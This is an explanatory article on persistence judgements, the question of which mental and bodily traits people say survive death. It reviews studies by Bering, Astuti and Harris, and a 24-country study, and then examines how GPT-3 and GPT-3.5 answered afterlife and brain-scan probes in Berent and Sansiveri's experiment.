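# Do Language Models Judge the Survival of Mental States After Death as People Do?

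## What does it mean to ask whether a mental state survives death?

Psychologists study how people think about minds and bodies by describing a person, saying that the person has died, and asking which of the person's traits continue. In one item, John can tell right from wrong, then dies, and the question is whether he can still tell right from wrong. Other items are about loving, walking, remembering or being hungry. Researchers have also put such questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to see whether their answers resemble people's.

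There is little evidence on models. *Davinci the Dualist* (Berent and Sansiveri, 2024) is the only study to test a model on each trait separately, and OpenAI has since retired the models used in that study. Researchers have given newer models general survey questions about religion and the afterlife, but have not asked them about each trait.

### What a "yes" can mean

Someone who answers that John can still tell right from wrong after he dies may be reasoning from religious doctrine. If her church teaches that the soul outlives the body, and she believes that moral knowledge belongs to the soul, she would conclude that John still has that knowledge.

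Her neighbour doesn't belong to a church and has never thought about the question. He says "yes" because it doesn't seem to him that knowing right from wrong would end when the heart stops. Psychologists in this field mostly want to study untaught answers like his, which are hard to isolate because nearly everyone grew up hearing stories of ghosts and heaven.

A third person may be answering from inside the story. In *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues told people in 24 countries a short story about Bill and his grandmother, who walked in the park together every week until she fell ill and died. They then asked questions such as whether she still loves Bill. The researchers concede that some people may have played along, as they would with a fairy tale. Others may have said "she still loves him" to describe a lasting bond, or because it felt cold to say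 that she no longer does. Wording matters too. Some participants read that a doctor told Bill his grandmother was dead. Others read that a priest, or a local equivalent such as an imam or a rabbi, told him she was with God, and the phrase "Now that she is with God" already implies that she is somewhere.

People may also answer "yes" simply because they are following the instructions. In *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions*, Berent, Boccagno and Hooley (2026) used a task that Berent's group had developed in earlier work on other subjects. They told participants that nobody knows whether there is an afterlife, but asked them to assume for the experiment that people continue to exist in some capacity after they die. Participants then judged which traits would carry over. A convinced atheist can answer "yes" under that instruction without contradicting herself, because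 she means only that the trait would continue if anything of the person did.

A "no" is also ambiguous. As Hoogeveen and colleagues point out, a person may believe that only a few people enter the afterlife, or that earthly memories do not carry over into it. Such a person could believe in heaven and still deny that the grandmother knows what Bill likes to eat.

A *persistence judgement* is an answer to the question of whether a given trait of a person continues after that person dies. Some papers call it a "continuity judgement". An *explicit afterlife belief* is a direct answer to a general question such as "Is there life after death?" Pew Research Center's *Beliefs about the afterlife* (2025) reports explicit beliefs from a survey in which respondents could answer, for instance, that there "definitely" or "probably" is life after death. Hoogeveen and colleagues collected both kinds of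 answer from the same people by adding to the story a seven-point item on how strongly they believed in life after death. The two can disagree, and how often they do among real respondents is a question for the human studies.

### Dualism as a doctrine and as an intuition

Researchers usually discuss persistence judgements under the heading of dualism, a word with two uses. In philosophy, it means the theory that mind and body are in some fundamental sense different kinds of things (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dualism*, 2003). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism and Mind* calls the most basic version substance dualism, which holds that mind and body consist of two distinct substances. Philosophers disagree about whether this theory is true.

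*Intuitive dualism* is the hypothesis that people tend to treat minds as separable from bodies without holding this as a doctrine. Berent (2024), in *Consciousness isn’t “hard”—it’s human psychology that makes it so!*, describes the tendency as tacit, meaning that people often do not notice they are keeping minds and bodies apart. A neuroscientist could reject dualism as a philosophical theory and still have the intuition. Evidence that many people have it would not make the philosophical theory any more likely to be true.

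The two also differ in how strict they are. A philosopher who holds that minds are not physical must hold this of every mind. *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* (Berent, 2023) instead describes the intuition as "soft" and graded, so other habits of thought can override it. Seeing may feel bodily compared with knowing, because it plainly involves the eyes, yet feel mental compared with the legs. This flexibility lets the hypothesis accommodate awkward cases, such as spirits who have left their bodies but still need food and drink. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a researcher can attribute any answer that doesn't fit to a competing bias.

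*Physicalism* here means the view that the mind is part of the physical world and ends with the body. It too can be a considered position or a mere leaning. Berent and colleagues set out how a person with each outlook should answer. Someone leaning to physicalism should deny that any trait outlasts the body, and should expect an exact copy of John's body to have all of his traits. Someone leaning to dualism should allow that traits, especially thoughts, can continue after death, and should doubt that the copy would have John's thoughts. A related question, the *brain-scan probe*, is whether a trait would show up in a scan of John's brain. A dualist should doubt this more for thoughts than for anger or walking. Researchers pair either the copy question or the scan question with the *afterlife probe*, the question of whether the trait continues after death, because a person who simply tends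 to say "yes" will say it to both.

A physicalist who is told to assume an afterlife must decide which traits a being would keep after death, even though she thinks no such being could exist. Her answers may reflect what she has picked up about ghosts from films more than what she thinks about minds.

There are other reasons not to infer dualism from a judgement that a mental state persists after death. Hoogeveen and colleagues treat a separation of mind and body as necessary but not sufficient for belief in an afterlife, since one can think that minds are not physical and also that they perish. The separation may not even be necessary. Some religious traditions teach that God will raise the dead bodily, and a believer who expects this can say that John will know right from wrong again without supposing that his mind ever existed apart from a body. For these reasons psychologists put little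 weight on a single "yes" and look instead at whether people attribute survival more readily to some traits than to others.

### The kinds of trait, and where the line falls

That comparison depends on how a researcher sorts the traits. In early work on the subject, the psychologist Bering distinguished purely biological needs, such as the need to eat, from five types of psychological state. These were psychobiological states (such as hunger), perceptions, emotions, desires, and epistemic states (knowing or thinking). Later researchers have mostly merged such classes into two, but in different ways.

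Hoogeveen and colleagues contrasted mental with bodily states, using three items for each. Berent (2023), in *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, instead compared two kinds of mental trait. Half of the 80 traits were *epistemic*, such as having a concept of a person or forming sentences, and half were *non-epistemic*, consisting of emotions and actions such as fear or squatting. She reasoned that people readily link walking to the legs and anger to the face but don't link concepts to any body part. Berent and Sansiveri took the traits for their study of language models from this line of work.

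| Kind of trait | Example | Hoogeveen and colleagues | Berent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought | knowing a favourite food; telling right from wrong | mental | epistemic |
| Desire | wanting to talk to Bill | mental | no separate class |
| Emotion | love, anger | mental | non-epistemic |
| Action | squatting, walking | not included | non-epistemic |
| Perception | hearing Bill's voice | bodily | no separate class |
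| Bodily need | hunger | bodily | not included |
| Organ function | a working brain | bodily | not included |

The two schemes classify love differently. In the grandmother story, love is among the states that dualism predicts will survive. In the 80-trait list, it is in the comparison group, the traits that should survive less readily than thoughts. A respondent who says that love and knowledge survive but hunger does not looks like a clear dualist under the first scheme, but may show no difference under the second. Two studies can therefore both report "dualist" answers, or disagree about them, without having measured the same contrast.

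Some traits are hard to classify as mental or bodily. Hoogeveen and colleagues acknowledge that hunger and hearing are, strictly, mental states too, since to be hungry is to feel something. They class both as bodily because they depend so closely on the body. Hearing is the more doubtful case, and what the person hears may matter. Saying that a grandmother hears her grandson's voice, unlike saying that she hears the traffic outside, comes close to saying that they are still in touch.

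### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a large mathematical function whose settings are learned from a lot of text. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and the training procedure adjusts the settings to make the actual next token a little more probable. Given a new text, the trained model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete.

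Put the item about John to such a model, with a request to answer only "yes" or "no", and most of the probability should fall on those two words. How the software picks between them depends on a setting called *temperature*. The model computes a score z for each token, and the probability of token i at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Take a case in which only two words are in play and, at temperature 1, "no" has a probability of 0.60 and "yes" 0.40. At temperature 2 the gap narrows to about 0.55 against 0.45. At 0.5 it widens to about 0.69 against 0.31. The formula breaks down at zero, where by convention the software takes the most probable token, so the printed answer is "no" practically every time.

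The printed answer would also be "no" if the probabilities of "no" and "yes" were 0.99 and 0.01. At temperature 0, a near tie and a near certainty can therefore produce the same answer, and researchers need the probabilities to tell them apart. Berent and Sansiveri set the temperature to 0 but also retrieved the ten most probable responses with their probabilities, and used these to calculate the share of "yes". They left out GPT-4, a newer model at the time, because OpenAI did not make those probabilities available for it. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the probability of "yes" then depends on what they wrote.

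A probability of 0.40 for "yes" is how likely the model is to produce that word next after one exact text, and a small change in the text can change it. It does not mean that 40 people in 100 would say yes, or that the model is 40 per cent sure of John's survival. Berent and Sansiveri sent each trait as a separate request, so the model had no memory of the earlier ones and they had to restate the scenario every time. A person working through forty traits, by contrast, remembers her earlier answers and may try to be consistent.

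A model that has learned only to predict text is a *base model*. It continues whatever text it receives, so "yes" may be the more likely continuation if the lines about John resemble a sermon, and "no" if they resemble a biology quiz. Companies turn a base model into an assistant through *post-training*. Typically, people write examples of good answers, people or other models rate the model's attempts, and further training makes the approved kind of answer more likely. The assistant follows instructions and declines some requests. It may also answer questions about death quite differently from the base model, even though both learned from the same text.

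How to interpret a model's answer also depends on the prompt, the text the model receives. In a *direct prompt*, the researcher asks the question without assigning the model a character. In a *persona prompt*, the researcher tells the model to answer as a described person, such as a retired Catholic teacher in Chile. A "yes" to the direct prompt is the model's default answer to that wording. A "yes" to the persona prompt is closer to a prediction of what such a person would say, and it could be correct even if the model's default answer is "no".

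### Three questions about a model's answers

Whether a model's answers match people's is a question of measurement. Researchers can settle it with comparable items, wording and scoring, without any theory of what happens inside the model.

A model might answer "no" about John because of the science writing in its training text, because post-training rewarded cautious answers, or because the prompt contained a clumsy pronoun. Agreement with people needs explaining just as much, since a model could reproduce the pattern of human answers through a process that no human uses.

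A model's answers might be evidence about the people who wrote the training text, about choices that a company made in post-training, or about some state of the model that deserves to be called belief. Berent and Sansiveri expressly decline to infer such a state from their results. Even agreement with people on all 80 traits would not settle whether a model has beliefs, because a good enough predictor of human answers would give the same answers.

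## Which traits do people say survive death?

### A dead man and a dead mouse

In 2002 the psychologist Jesse Bering published a study of what people think a dead man can still do. His 84 participants read a one-page story about a man called Richard, who died instantly when his car hit a utility pole. Bering asked them whether Richard could still taste the breath mint he had just eaten, see the paramedics or think about his wife, and also asked about biological needs such as eating and drinking. According to the University of Arkansas' *Reading the Minds of the Dead*, the participants then filled in a questionnaire that sorted them into six groups by their beliefs about death. *Extinctivists*, for example, agreed that a person's conscious personality ends for good when the body dies.

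Whatever their beliefs, people said far more often that psychological states continued after death than that biological ones did, and they said this most often about thoughts and emotions. This is not very surprising, since most participants believed in some kind of afterlife. The answers of extinctivists, who believe the mind ends at death, are more puzzling. In Scientific American's *Never Say Die*, Bering reports that 32 per cent of their answers about emotions and desires, and 36 per cent of their answers about knowledge, implied that these states survive.

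These percentages are shares of answers, not of people, so the extinctivists answered as their stated belief would predict about two-thirds of the time. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite the same study as finding that over half of the extinctivists said such states continue. Both figures can be right if the second counts everyone who said so at least once.

Extinctivists and agnostics also took twice as long to deny that thoughts and emotions continued as to deny that the other states did. Bering concluded that they had to override a natural inclination to say "yes". Another possible explanation is that a question about what a dead man believes takes longer to work out than one about whether he is thirsty.

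Some answers are hard to score. One extinctivist told Bering that Richard would know he was dead, because there is no afterlife and Richard would see that now. Taken literally, the answer implies that a dead man can know things, but the participant may have been speaking loosely.

In a 2004 study, Bering and David Bjorklund put similar questions to 200 children aged three to twelve. The children watched a puppet show in which an alligator ate Baby Mouse, and the researchers told them that the mouse was no longer alive. The three- to five-year-olds were the most likely to say that his mind carried on. Most of them gave answers of this kind, for example that he was still hungry or still angry with his brother. Yet 85 per cent of them also said that his brain no longer worked, and they knew that he no longer needed food.

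Bering argues that if children learned from adults that the mind survives death, they should express this idea more often as they grow older and hear more about heaven. They expressed it less often, so he thinks children start out assuming that the mind survives and later partly unlearn this. But a child who knows that the dead mouse needs no food and still calls him hungry may only have failed to infer that he can't be hungry. Bering himself says the preschoolers seemed to have trouble applying what they knew about death to the mind.

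In 2005 the two researchers and Carlos Hernández Blasi repeated the experiment at a Catholic school and a secular school in Castellón, Spain. A large majority of the five- and six-year-olds at both schools said that the mouse's mental states survived. Among older children, those at the Catholic school said so more often.

### The same question after a different story

The psychologists Paul Harris and Marta Giménez suspected that children hold two ideas of death and use one or the other depending on the situation. In a 2005 study, they told seven- and eleven-year-olds at secular state schools in Madrid about a grandparent who had died. In one version a doctor talked to the grandchild about the death, and in the other a priest did. Children who heard about the doctor said that most processes stop, while those who heard about the priest said that some continue. In general, the children were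 more likely to say that mental processes continue than that bodily ones do. The eleven-year-olds showed the two ideas of death more clearly than the seven-year-olds, the opposite of what Bering's argument from age would predict.

Harris and the anthropologist Rita Astuti then studied the question in a Vezo village in Madagascar. The Vezo are a fishing people who tell their ancestors before building a house and offer them food and rum when the ancestors seem angry. They also see a lot of death. Children play with dying fish and watch the slaughter of oxen, and a family may keep an elder's corpse in the village for three or four days.

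Astuti and Harris (2008), in *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar*, interviewed 56 children and adolescents aged 8 to 17 and 46 adults. Half heard about Rampy, who fell ill and died, in a story that focused on his corpse. The other half heard about Rapeto, an elder with many descendants, and how his family built his tomb. Everyone then answered 14 questions, seven about the body (does his heart beat?) and seven about the mind (does he know his wife's name?).

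People said on average that 12.1 of the 14 processes had stopped after the corpse story, and 9.9 after the tomb story. Among those who heard about the corpse, 46 per cent of children and 35 per cent of adults said that everything stops, compared with 4 per cent of children and 17 per cent of adults who heard about the tomb. This comparison isolates the effect of context better than the story about the priest does, because a corpse can also be "over there at the tombs", but not "with God".

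Even after the tomb story, people who make offerings to their ancestors denied most of the processes. Those they did not deny were mainly thoughts. On average, adults answered no to 1.25 of three questions about knowing, remembering and missing one's children, compared with 2.14 of three about seeing, hearing and feeling hungry. In *Ancestors and the afterlife*, Astuti concludes that the Vezo believe in a spirit's survival only in some contexts.

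The age pattern was again the opposite of Bering's. Adults and children denied bodily processes equally often, but adults denied fewer mental processes (4.25 of seven, against 5.22 for children). In a second study, seven-year-olds consistently said that everything stops, while five-year-olds answered with no consistent pattern. If people naturally start out believing that the mind survives, the five-year-olds should have favoured that answer. In *Does the body survive death*, Watson-Jones, Busch and colleagues compared people in Austin, Texas, with people on the Pacific island of Tanna. They also describe mounting evidence that answers that the mind survives become more common with age.

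Their study also suggests that a religious story doesn't have the same effect everywhere. In the United States, it increased "yes" answers for both biological and psychological processes, while in Tanna, Vanuatu, it mostly increased them for biological ones.

### Twenty-four countries

Hoogeveen and colleagues set out to replicate earlier studies that, by their count, had between 46 and 260 adults each. None of the earlier researchers had registered their predictions in advance. Hoogeveen and colleagues did, and their study had 10,195 participants. Each person read the story of Bill and his grandmother and answered yes or no about six traits. The table shows the percentage who said "yes" in the whole sample and in seven of the countries.

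| Sample | Hungry | Working brain | Hears Bill | Knows his favourite food | Wants to talk to him | Loves him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 countries | 5 | 11 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 59 |
| Singapore | 13 | 26 | 51 | 65 | 72 | 82 |
| China | 11 | 27 | 34 | 50 | 63 | 82 |
| Japan | 3 | 8 | 34 | 59 | 66 | 75 |
| India | 28 | 42 | 52 | 65 | 59 | 73 |
| United States | 4 | 9 | 43 | 50 | 52 | 69 |
| Morocco | 4 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 39 | 55 |
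| Netherlands | 2 | 4 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 31 |

The most stable result is that people say mental traits survive death more often than bodily ones. Overall, they said "yes" to 47.4 per cent of the mental traits and 16.1 per cent of the bodily ones. The researchers compared several statistical models of this gap, including one with no gap in any country, one in which the gap varies in size but is always higher for mental traits, and one in which some countries reverse it. The data favoured the model in which the gap varies in size but not direction, by about eleven to one over the model that allowed reversals.

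The size of the gap between mental and bodily traits depends partly on how hearing is classified. Hearing drew far more "yes" answers than the other two bodily traits, and in most countries people's answers about it went together with their answers about the mental traits. The odds of a "yes" were about five and a half times as high for mental traits as for bodily ones when hearing was counted as bodily, and about three times as high when it was counted as mental.

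The most common response, both in the whole sample and in 19 of the 24 countries, was "no" to all six questions. In the other five countries (China, India, Japan, Romania and Singapore), the most common number of "yes" answers was three or four.

About 39 per cent of participants said that no traits survive death. The other 61 per cent said "yes" to roughly 78 per cent of the mental traits and 26 per cent of the bodily ones. The overall average of 47.4 per cent for mental traits can therefore mislead, because the sample is closer to a mixture of people who think everything ends and people who strongly favour mental traits than to a group who are each half convinced.

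The most religious participants were about 46 percentage points more likely than the least religious to say that a trait continues after death. Their gap between mental and bodily traits was also larger, at 43 points compared with 17 for the least religious. Replacing the doctor with a priest or other religious figure made participants about ten points more likely to say that a trait continues, though there was no convincing effect in Morocco, and it did not widen the gap between mental and bodily traits.

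Differences between countries are harder to interpret. The Dutch participants came from an online panel, had an average age of 58 and were mostly men, while those in Singapore were students with an average age of 22. The researchers also warn that the six traits do not group together the same way in every country, so an effect of the same size may mean different things in Italy and China.

### Do trait answers go beyond explicit belief?

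The answers of Bering's extinctivists suggest that people attribute more to the dead than they admit to believing. Hoogeveen and colleagues could check this on a much larger scale because they had both the stated beliefs of every participant and what each attributed to the dead. The table shows the percentage of all participants who gave each combination of answers.

| | "Yes" to at least one trait | "No" to all six traits |
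|---|---|---|
| At least some belief in an afterlife | 55.2 | 19.4 |
| No belief in an afterlife | 5.8 | 19.6 |

Some people believed in an afterlife but said that no trait survives death. They outnumbered, by more than three to one, those who did not believe in an afterlife but said that some trait survives. Hoogeveen and colleagues see this as a problem for intuitive dualism, because if people naturally sense that the mind survives death but learn about heaven through teaching, the intuition should be more common than the doctrine.

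However, anyone who scored above 1 on the seven-point scale counted as having some belief, so a person who chose 2 was included in the top row. Such a person could answer "no" to every trait with little contradiction. The yes-or-no format has a similar effect, because someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the grandmother still loves Bill will probably answer "no".

The bottom row bears more directly on Bering's result. About 23 per cent of those who rejected an afterlife said "yes" to at least one trait. The figure was 16.9 per cent among atheists who rejected it, and even they favoured mental over bodily traits in every country. So the inconsistency Bering found is real, but only a minority showed it in this sample, compared with more than half in his. Part of the difference may come from method, since Bering asked more questions, which gave each person more chances to say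 "yes", and his 84 participants, divided into six groups, can't have included many extinctivists.

The anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2021 from a study of six populations, some of them in small-scale societies. They too found that people more often say mental traits survive death than bodily ones. But in every population, most people gave mostly non-dualist answers. Barrett's team concluded that people can think of minds as separable from bodies, but by default judge that mental states end with the body. They called this *intuitive materialism*. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* (Van Elk, 2022) argues that the 24-country results fit this account better than they fit universal dualism.

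In one version of the abstract for their 24-country study, Hoogeveen and colleagues call intuitive materialism "the cross-cultural norm" and attribute dualism to culture. In another, they say only that materialist beliefs and belief in mental continuity are both widespread. The second wording is safer, because someone who answers "no" to all six questions may be relying on what she has learned about the brain rather than on intuition.

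Pew Research Center found that half or more of adults in nearly every country it surveyed say there is definitely or probably life after death. The share ranges from 38 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in Indonesia. In the United States it is 70 per cent, and 42 per cent among Americans with no religious affiliation. Age differences vary by country. In the United Kingdom, 64 per cent of adults under 35 believe in life after death, compared with 43 per cent of those aged 50 or over, while in the United States older people are slightly more likely to believe.

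Pew did not define "life after death", so people who said yes could have meant heaven, rebirth or something vaguer. In the United States, fewer people hold the more specific beliefs it asked about, with 36 per cent saying that the spirits of ancestors can help or harm them and 31 per cent believing in reincarnation.

Whether people in a country say they believe in life after death is a poor guide to how they will answer about single traits. Pew found Indians and Japanese among the least likely in the Asia-Pacific region to say there is life after death. Yet India and Japan are two of the five countries where the most common response to the grandmother story was that several traits survive, and about three-quarters of participants in each said that she still loves Bill. Differences between the samples may explain some of this, and tradition may explain more. Hoogeveen and colleagues note that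 under 20 per cent of people in China have a religious affiliation, while over 70 per cent take part in ancestor worship. Someone who honours her dead grandmother at a family altar may still tell an interviewer that she doesn't believe in "life after death".

*What happens after death*, on the same Madagascan research, gives an anthropological reason for asking about traits. What Vezo adults say about how children inherit their features differs from the knowledge they use to predict whom a child will look like, so what they say about death may be just as incomplete.

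### Thoughts, copied bodies and the living brain

Berent's studies show only whether people treat thoughts differently from other traits. They can't show how many people think that the mind survives, since her participants assume an afterlife for the sake of the experiment. Berent's *How to tell a dualist?* describes a study that combined the afterlife probe with the question about an exact replica of the person's body.

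Participants judged the replica less likely to have the person's thoughts than the person's other traits. In the afterlife task, they did not judge thoughts less likely than other traits to survive. Berent summarises the wider set of studies in stronger terms, saying that people judge knowledge less likely than other traits to show up in a replica or a brain scan, and more likely to persist after death. This reversal is the best evidence in this line of work because it rules out some simpler explanations. Someone who finds knowledge too abstract to picture, for instance, might rate it low in both tasks, but would have no reason to rate it low in one and high in the other.

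People's answers about the afterlife depend on more than dualism. Participants thought that knowing the difference between living and lifeless things was more likely to persist than knowing the difference between Paris and London. Berent attributes this to *essentialism*, the belief that living things have an inborn inner nature. People see knowledge that seems innate as part of who a person really is, so they are more likely to say it survives than something learned at school.

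The pattern is weaker in some groups. Hibbert (2022), in *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural*, describes how Berent and colleagues compared autistic and non-autistic people. Autistic participants were more likely to expect thoughts to carry over to the replica, and only non-autistic participants expected thoughts to persist after death. Berent attributes this to *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what other people think and feel, on which autistic people score lower. In a separate study of 80 traits, she reported a weaker mind–body divide in men than in women.

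These results suggest that skill at understanding other people contributes to dualist answers, but group comparisons can't establish this, because the groups may differ in other ways. On a related question, Van Elk finds that people who are better at inferring others' mental states tend to hold stronger supernatural beliefs, but the effects are small, and people with many autistic traits can still have such beliefs.

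Berent's results also fit poorly with the answers to the grandmother story. Berent expects thoughts to survive more readily than emotions, but in all 24 countries, more people said that the grandmother loves Bill than that she knows what he likes to eat, by 17 percentage points overall. The two items aren't well matched, since love for a grandson is central to the story and his favourite food is a detail. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest testing whether people say that love and kindness survive more often than anger and jealousy, which could mean that they are idealising the dead. Until someone runs that test, the high figure for love can't count as evidence about emotions in general.

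### Why people might answer this way

The psychologist Paul Bloom, among others, has argued that people are natural dualists. On one version of this view, people can think of a living thing either as an agent with goals and feelings or as a physical object. When someone dies, people can stop thinking of them as an object but keep thinking of them as an agent. This would explain why people in every place studied say mental traits survive death more often than physical ones, and why the youngest children in Castellón gave similar answers at both schools.

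It does not explain why so many adults say that everything stops. A defender can reply that education has suppressed the intuition, and Hoogeveen and colleagues, who tested only adults, can't rule that out. But then children should start out as dualists, and the Vezo five-year-olds showed no such pattern. Researchers have also looked for the intuition in people's behaviour. *The role of implicit and explicit beliefs in grave good practices* reports on three studies of what people in the United States and New Zealand put, or would put, into a grave. Jewellery, photographs and other sentimental objects were common. The mourners may have meant the dead person to use these things, but a photograph in a coffin can also comfort the person who put it there.

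Van Elk thinks that people mostly learn these ideas from their culture. Children are more likely to take up their parents' faith if the parents visibly practise it, and he found that such displays predict supernatural belief better than thinking style or skill at inferring what others think. His view fits the finding that survival answers become more common with age in Spain and Madagascar. It less easily explains why such different cultures would all teach that love is more likely than hunger to survive death, or why atheists rank the two in the same order. Perhaps every culture has stories of ghosts who love and remember but rarely have bodily needs, and atheists have heard them too. That would explain the shared order, but not why people everywhere tell such stories.

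Bering's explanation is that nobody can imagine what it is like not to exist. People judge what Richard is experiencing by drawing on their own experience, which has never included being without consciousness. They know what it is like not to be hungry or tired, because those states come and go, but thought and feeling seem always to be there. This would explain why extinctivists were slow to deny that Richard still thinks and feels.

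This explanation fits the 24-country figures less well. Wanting to talk to someone comes and goes, yet people said this wish survives death as often as they said knowledge does. Hearing can stop, as hunger can, but people said hearing survives 33 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for hunger. About two in five participants said that none of the six traits survives. They may have reasoned that a dead brain can't love anyone, without trying to imagine the grandmother's point of view.

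The philosopher Mitch Hodge accepts the experimental results but denies that they show dualism. In *Mind-Body Dualism as Applied to Supernatural Agents* (Cognition and Culture), he argues that people think of the dead as they think of absent friends, as being somewhere and doing something. They picture dead relatives hugging or talking, which takes a body, though they imagine this body as separate from the corpse. They don't picture them digesting, because digestion has no social importance. Readers likewise don't picture Sherlock Holmes using the toilet, but they don't conclude from this that he is a disembodied mind.

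Hodge instead separates states that help to predict what someone will do, such as goals, beliefs and feelings, from those that do not. This explains why a child might say that Baby Mouse is hungry but does not need to eat, since hunger is a reason to act. Adults' answers are a problem for this account, because it implies that a fair number of them would say hunger survives death, and only 5 per cent do.

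Chris Kavanagh, replying to Hodge on the same site, objects that people only sometimes picture the dead with bodies. He can imagine his dead relatives welcoming a new arrival with a hug, but he can also think of them as caring about the family without imagining their bodies. He adds that moving to another realm usually seems to require something that can leave the body. Hodge answers that even what leaves the body tends to look like a person, as when a translucent figure in a film steps into someone else's body. The grandmother questions can't show who is right, because a person may say "she still loves him" whether or not they picture her with a body.

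Hoogeveen and colleagues asked people directly how mind and body are related, using pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. People who chose circles with less overlap favoured mental traits no more than others did. So the preference for mental traits may not reflect a view about mind and body, or at least not one that people can report.

People don't give a single answer for a language model to match. If a model said "no" to all six grandmother questions, it would give the most common human response but miss the tendency, found in every country, to say that love survives more often than hunger. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.59 for love and 0.05 for hunger, it would match the averages of a sample in which a large share of people said that nothing survives. If it rated knowledge as more likely to survive than love, it would fit Berent's prediction but contradict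 the results in all 24 countries.

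## How did the first language models tested answer?

Berent and Sansiveri wanted to know whether a program that learns from text would pick up the human habit of treating thoughts as less bodily than anger or walking. They tested two OpenAI models, which they call GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The first was davinci, a base model from the GPT-3 family. The second was text-davinci-003, a later model from the GPT-3.5 family that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Both are now several generations out of date, so their answers are a poor guide to how current models would answer.

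### Eighty traits and five wordings

The 80 traits, half epistemic and half non-epistemic, came from earlier experiments with people. For each trait, the researchers sent the model a short text about John. The brain-scan probe specified an fMRI scan, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain while a person does something.

Most versions began by stating that John has the trait. Without that sentence, a "no" might mean only that few people have it. Every prompt ended with an instruction to answer yes or no, and short labels marked where the question began and where the answer should go. Without the labels, a base model might have written more sentences about John instead of answering.

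With the temperature at 0, the researchers scored each answer by the probabilities of the two words:

score = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.20, with the other half spread over words such as "maybe", its score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 0.60. A score above 0.5 means that "yes" was more probable than "no". The researchers averaged the scores for each class of traits, and the difference between the two averages is the *trait effect*. In a dualist pattern, epistemic traits would have the lower average in the brain-scan probe and the higher average in the afterlife probe.

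The researchers used five versions of the brain-scan probe to test how much the answers depended on wording. The table shows what each version contained and how it worded the question for one trait, telling right from wrong.

| Version | States John's trait | Uses the label "thought" | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | "Will this thought show up in his brain scan?" |
| 2 | no | yes | "Will this thought show up in his brain scan?" |
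| 3 | no | yes | "Will a thought show up in his brain scan?" |
| 4 | yes | no | "Will distinguishing between right and wrong show up in his brain scan?" |
| 5 | yes | no | "Will this show up in an fMRI brain scan?" |

For emotions and actions, the label changed to match. Versions 2 and 3, which omit what John can do, were controls. If a model still treated thoughts differently in those versions, the label alone would be enough to produce the difference.

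Before the main study, the researchers tried similar questions with known answers. In one set, John can add one plus one, and the model has to say whether his answer will be two, or whether it will be one. GPT-3.5 was right every time, while GPT-3 was right 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance. According to the article, the pilot confirmed that davinci could tell questions that call for "yes" from those that call for "no", but GPT-3 could not do this on these sums. That makes its answers about brain scans hard to interpret, because a score near 0.5 may mean only that the content of the question had little effect.

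### Answers about brain scans

Each cell of the next table shows the average score for epistemic traits, followed by the average for non-epistemic traits.

| Version | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: trait and label | 0.54, 0.63 | 0.05, 0.88 | not asked |
| 2: label only ("this thought") | 0.50, 0.57 | 0.00, 0.02 | not asked |
| 3: label only ("a thought") | 0.49, 0.55 | 0.01, 1.00 | not asked |
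| 4: trait only, repeated in full | 0.55, 0.57 | 0.68, 0.88 | not asked |
| 5: trait only, then "this" | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.34, 0.58 |

GPT-3 gave epistemic traits slightly lower scores than other traits in every version, though in Version 4 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The twenty people who answered Version 5 scored epistemic traits 0.25 lower than the others, about six times GPT-3's difference of 0.04 with the same wording. On balance, these people also answered that thoughts would not show up in a scan, while GPT-3 answered that they would.

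GPT-3.5 produced much larger trait effects, but they came mostly from the word "thought". When the prompt included both the trait and its label, epistemic traits scored 0.05 and the others 0.88. When the prompt described the trait without the label, epistemic traits rose to 0.68 while the others stayed at 0.88. Asked whether telling right from wrong would show up in a scan, GPT-3.5 answered with a firm "no" if the prompt labelled it a thought and leaned towards "yes" if it did not. When the prompt referred only to "a thought", without naming a trait, the trait effect was 0.99, the largest in the study.

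Changing "this" to "a" in the prompts that named no trait moved the score for emotions and actions from 0.02 to 1.00. Berent and Sansiveri attribute this to difficulty with the word "this", which has to refer back to something. In Version 2 it has nothing to refer to, so a human reader might be confused too. But Version 1 also uses "this", and there GPT-3.5 mostly answered "yes" for emotions and actions, so the word can't be the whole problem.

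Version 5 also differs from the rest in that it says John *can* do something and asks whether this will show up in a scan, without saying that he is doing it at the time. An ability that John isn't using might well not show up. If so, GPT-3.5's zeros would be a literal answer to an odd question, though people who read the same words said "yes" to more than half of the emotions and actions.

The best evidence for a human-like pattern comes from Version 4, which describes the trait in full and never calls it a thought. In that version, epistemic traits scored 0.20 lower than the others, close to the difference of 0.25 among people. GPT-3.5's scores for the 80 traits also correlated with people's at 0.468, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Some of that agreement arises because both GPT-3.5 and people gave epistemic traits lower scores as a class, but the published statistics imply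 that this difference alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.14. Most of the agreement must therefore concern individual traits within a class, such as which of two thoughts a scan is more likely to show. For GPT-3, the same calculation leaves very little agreement beyond the class difference.

This result has limits too. GPT-3.5's average for epistemic traits was above 0.5, so its answers leaned towards thoughts showing up in the brain, while people's leaned the other way. The correlation also compares GPT-3.5's answers to one wording with people's answers to another, because GPT-3.5's scores in Version 5, the wording that people had read, were all practically zero. Version 5 therefore gives the only exact comparison, and there people showed a clear trait effect while GPT-3.5 showed none.

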